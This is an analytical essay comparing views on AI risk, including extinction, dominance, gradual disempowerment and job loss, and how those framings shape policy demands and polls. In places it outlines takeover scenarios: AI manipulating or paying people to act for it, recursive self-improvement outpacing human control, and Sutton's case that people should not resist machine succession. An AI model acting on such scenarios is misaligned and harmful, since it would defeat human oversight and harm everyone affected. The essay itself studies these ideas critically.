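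These agents were also far from surpassing people at everything. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio argues that AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people on every front, as long as it could manipulate people or pay them to act for it. Superiority on every metric is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for catastrophe. It makes the third and fourth claims more plausible, though, because people would find it harder to check work they couldn't understand.

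The extra claims help to explain why estimates of the danger differ so much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, describes experts as divided between a 2 to 20 per cent chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance of over 90 per cent. Someone who gives each of the four claims a 60 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, arrives at 13 per cent. To reach 90 per cent the same way, she would have to give each claim a chance of more than 97 per cent.

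### Obsolete without being attacked

Machines could also stay under control and still leave most people worse off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' views into "dominance", "extinction" and "replacement" doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. Its proponents, like those of the extinction doctrine, expect very fast progress, but they assume that the builders can control what they build. An AI under its owners' control could then be a disaster for everyone else if it were far enough ahead of rival systems to defeat rival armies.

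In the replacement doctrine, machines take over some or most human work, but civilisation continues and people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. The fear of irrelevance also begins with machines taking over work, but it ends with people losing their income and influence. This conclusion assumes that people have income and influence only because others need them. British pensioners are a counterexample as long as democracy works, because they keep both after they stop working. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that democracy would stop working.

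Amadori and colleagues count a gradual transfer of control to machines as one version of the extinction doctrine, although it begins with the same loss of jobs as the replacement doctrine. Tao Lin's forecast of permanent unemployment could therefore fit either doctrine, depending on who owns the machines and whether governments still answer to people who don't work.

### Machines as heirs

Hans Moravec warned that robot companies could price people out of food and land, but he was fairly calm about machines taking over. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described future robots as humanity's offspring, who would work for their ageing parents for a time and then go their own way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and shouldn't resist it.

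The claim that the future should belong to machines if they surpass people needs a premise about value. Being better at a task doesn't give anyone a right to replace those who are worse at it, just as a champion swimmer has no right to a slower swimmer's house. Moravec's comparison with children also leaves out what makes inheritance acceptable to most parents. They chose to have the children, they would have died anyway, and they expect the children to enjoy life. Machines could take over while people were still alive and wanted to go on living. If the machines also felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the inheritance.

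### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that today's AI systems feel nothing, whether pain, joy, fear or love, and have no sense of their place in the world. She describes an AI tool as "dark inside". She concludes that a machine can have superhuman speed or accuracy without being more than a human. In her view, even the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI system.

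At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or the ability to reflect on itself could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor thinks definitions like this have quietly replaced a more ambitious one. For decades, researchers defined AGI as a machine equivalent to the human mind, and IBM's description of the goal still includes a self-aware consciousness. OpenAI's charter defines AGI only as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

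Vallor argues that this reduces human intelligence to what the market will pay for and treats everything else about people as irrelevant. She gives the example of Colossus, the British computer that cracked codes faster than people could in the Second World War. A machine that beats people at a vast number of tasks, rather than one, is more than human only if a person is just a very versatile machine for completing tasks. Some people seem to accept that description. When she points out in lectures that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language and doesn't experience what its words describe, someone usually replies in all seriousness, "But so are we."

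She concludes that the word "superhuman" is itself harmful because it leads people to value their own agency and judgement less. She blames enthusiasts and alarmists equally. According to Nautilus, her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) argues that both assume a false kinship between machines and people, which could encourage people to defer to machines and give up their own wisdom.

The most important reply is that a machine's danger depends on what it does. A system needn't feel anything to shut down a power grid, and Bengio's definition is useful because it describes performance, which people can observe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends the related word "superintelligence" by citing a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to the word to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size has several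 dimensions, so a long thin snake is hard to rank against a human, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than both.

This reply works against anyone who infers from Vallor's argument that AI is safe, but Vallor doesn't infer that herself. She agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in defence systems and critical infrastructure is dangerous and that governments urgently need better ways to control it. Her own conclusion depends on a different premise, that hearing machines called superhuman makes people think less of themselves. That may be true, but she supports it with examples from lectures and public debate, not measurements. Chess players have called their programs superhuman for years and still admire human champions.

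Her argument gives people a reason not to judge their worth by test scores, and it counts against Moravec's idea of machines as heirs. But it doesn't ease the fear of losing wages, since a machine can take over a job without having an inner life.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, spoke directly about the fear at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul on 9 July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applied a framework he had developed with Sayash Kapoor in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and by "normal" they mean that it will do so by the same route as earlier technologies.

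That route has four stages. Researchers improve the underlying models, companies turn the models into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations restructure around the products. In software, for example, models became useful to programmers through coding agents. Programmers at first described what they wanted and accepted whatever the agent wrote, and later developed more careful methods. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and hasn't really begun even in software. He speculates that companies may eventually make software for their own teams instead of buying a product that millions of people use.

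Narayanan's historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam engine used to drive all the machines in a building through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric one and leaving everything else in place, but this didn't work. It took them 40 years to learn that electricity could deliver power wherever it was needed, so that a factory could be arranged around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. Narayanan expects AI agents to disappoint in the same way if they are used as "drop-in replacements" for employees.

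He also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even though people should take recursive self-improvement seriously. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build successively better AI systems. He expects future jobs to be radically different and describes people and AI working together as a "co-superintelligence".

Narayanan also draws practical advice from this. Someone who thinks AI will replace everyone within a few years may try to get rich before their skills lose their value, as he says many in Silicon Valley have. If AI instead amplifies human abilities, that person will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to build skills. The warning is fair, but someone who spends those years building skills that machines then take over may end up with neither a job nor savings.

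The framework needs two additional premises to support the conclusion that people will keep their roles. Organisations must go on adapting slowly even when AI can help them adapt, and there must still be work for people once the adaptation is complete. Factory workers kept their jobs after electrification because the new factories needed them, but a slow change could also end with firms that need no workers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls the thesis "a very weak claim" about how technology affects society, and separates it from any particular impact. The thesis is therefore a much stronger reason to expect time to prepare than to expect permanent employment.

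The most detailed reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself recursively within 2 to 10 years. It argues that the most eager users determine how fast a technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that institutions making decisions about crime, insurance and child welfare mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. The group replies that people bypassed the institutions. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

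These figures show that individuals take up AI quickly, but not that they rely on it for much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Anthropic's interviews with 58 firms also fit their account better, because automation often stalled when firms tried to reorganise.

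The reply is stronger for AI companies themselves. They can use a new model for research as soon as it works, without waiting for a hospital board or a regulator. If this made AI much more capable, the systems could take over some of the slow work of designing products and reorganising firms. The 40 years that factory owners needed would then be a poor guide to how long AI will take. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry faces more obstacles, since companies have to build robots and refit factories, but doesn't think these are insurmountable.

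Narayanan himself allows for this possibility. He says that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. In their essay, he and Kapoor expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there need be no such moment, but says that continuous growth can still be explosive and dangerous.

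The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will improve faster than society can adapt. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as in earlier years suggests that AI is already speeding up research, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will be self-reinforcing. For most jobs today, Narayanan's account fits the evidence better. But his exception covers the situation that Lin and others fear, so his framework can't be used to rule that situation out.

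### How the framing shapes what people demand

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 70,000 people have signed it. Its preamble mentions concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to extinction. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its director, Anthony Aguirre, accused AI companies of racing to build AI "designed to replace people".

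The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and strong public support for building it. The first condition doesn't address obsolescence, since a perfectly obedient system could meet it and still take everyone's job. People could reject such a system for making them unemployable only by withholding their support under the second condition. The prohibition also wouldn't cover ordinary chatbots, even if they kept graduates from finding work.

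"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asks for much less and does not mention jobs. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

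thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures on the first evening, which found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. That was about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their employees, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

The letter's wording helped it win that support. It refers to "emerging risks" without saying whether these include human extinction. Soares criticised this as playing down the danger. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get or whether to slow down now. A letter this broad could also have included a sentence about livelihoods, but it didn't need one because its subject is losing control of AI research.

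Slower progress might help workers anyway, since in Korinek and Suh's model slower automation gives investment more time to keep wages up. But tools designed to prevent a loss of control might never come into use if the machines stayed under human control and only put people out of work.

Two weeks before the letter, economists had issued a statement that began with the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and two colleagues organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that over 200 economists signed, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the industrial revolution in far less time, with large-scale job losses among the risks. They asked for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act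 Now*, 2026) that would steer AI towards complementing people, but did not ask anyone to stop or slow down.

Governments also have older policies for people who lose their jobs. The table compares what each approach could do for a worker replaced by a machine that does exactly what its owner wants.

| Demand | Danger it mainly addresses | What it could do for the replaced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | Loss of control and extinction, with obsolescence among other concerns | Nothing if a less capable machine took the job |
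| Develop tools to slow AI research | AI improving faster than people can control it | Buy time, if governments used the tools |
| Steer AI towards complementing people | Rapid job losses | Keep the job useful, if firms responded to the incentives |
| Retrain workers | Outdated skills | Help as long as other jobs exist |
| Pay benefits or share ownership of machines | Lost wages | Replace income as long as the state or the courts uphold the claim |

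Someone who fears both extinction and poverty would need more than one of these policies, because benefits can't stop a machine that nobody controls, and controlling the machine doesn't provide anyone with an income.

The policies can also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because its main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. For example, if a government allowed only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI, those companies could become even richer and more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of accidents and misuse.

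They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that are disastrous for people, a "speculative" risk, because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that nobody can calculate the risk of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less and another quarter at 40 per cent or more, yet governments still prepare for it. Uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it. But this argument supports preparing for a slowdown more clearly than it supports an immediate prohibition, since preparation sacrifices far less if the danger does not exist.

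### Whether extinction stories distract from jobs

Critics of the extinction framing often say that it distracts from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three preregistered experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

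Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people worried much more about the immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. Bengio had also rejected the idea that we must choose between present and catastrophic harms, and proposed regulation that would cover both.

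The experiments do not show whether distraction happens among politicians and journalists. Survey participants can worry about many risks at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and work on extinction leaves less of it for unemployment benefits. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. They did not test Vallor's claim that talk of superhuman machines lowers people's opinion of themselves.

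### What people say they fear

Polls show widespread concern about both jobs and catastrophe. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 per cent of American adults thought AI could threaten civilisation. A Politico poll in September 2026 put the figure at 63 per cent. The small difference is surprising, because machines improved enormously between the two polls and the Hugging Face break-in was in the news before the second. It suggests that most people's views on this question change little as the technology improves.

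Even more people worry about permanent unemployment. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A larger share, 77 per cent, were concerned that someone would use AI to cause political chaos. About two-thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions.

Such percentages show how many people share a worry when a pollster mentions it, not how much it matters to them. The Pew Research Center also surveyed Americans in 2025 and asked those who saw high risks for society to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken people's abilities and their connections with one another. This answer is closer to Vallor's worry about human agency than to PauseAI's worry about extinction.

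In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its statement, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for that policy, and the question combined two positions. The 64 per cent could include both people who would accept losing their jobs to a safe machine and people who never would.
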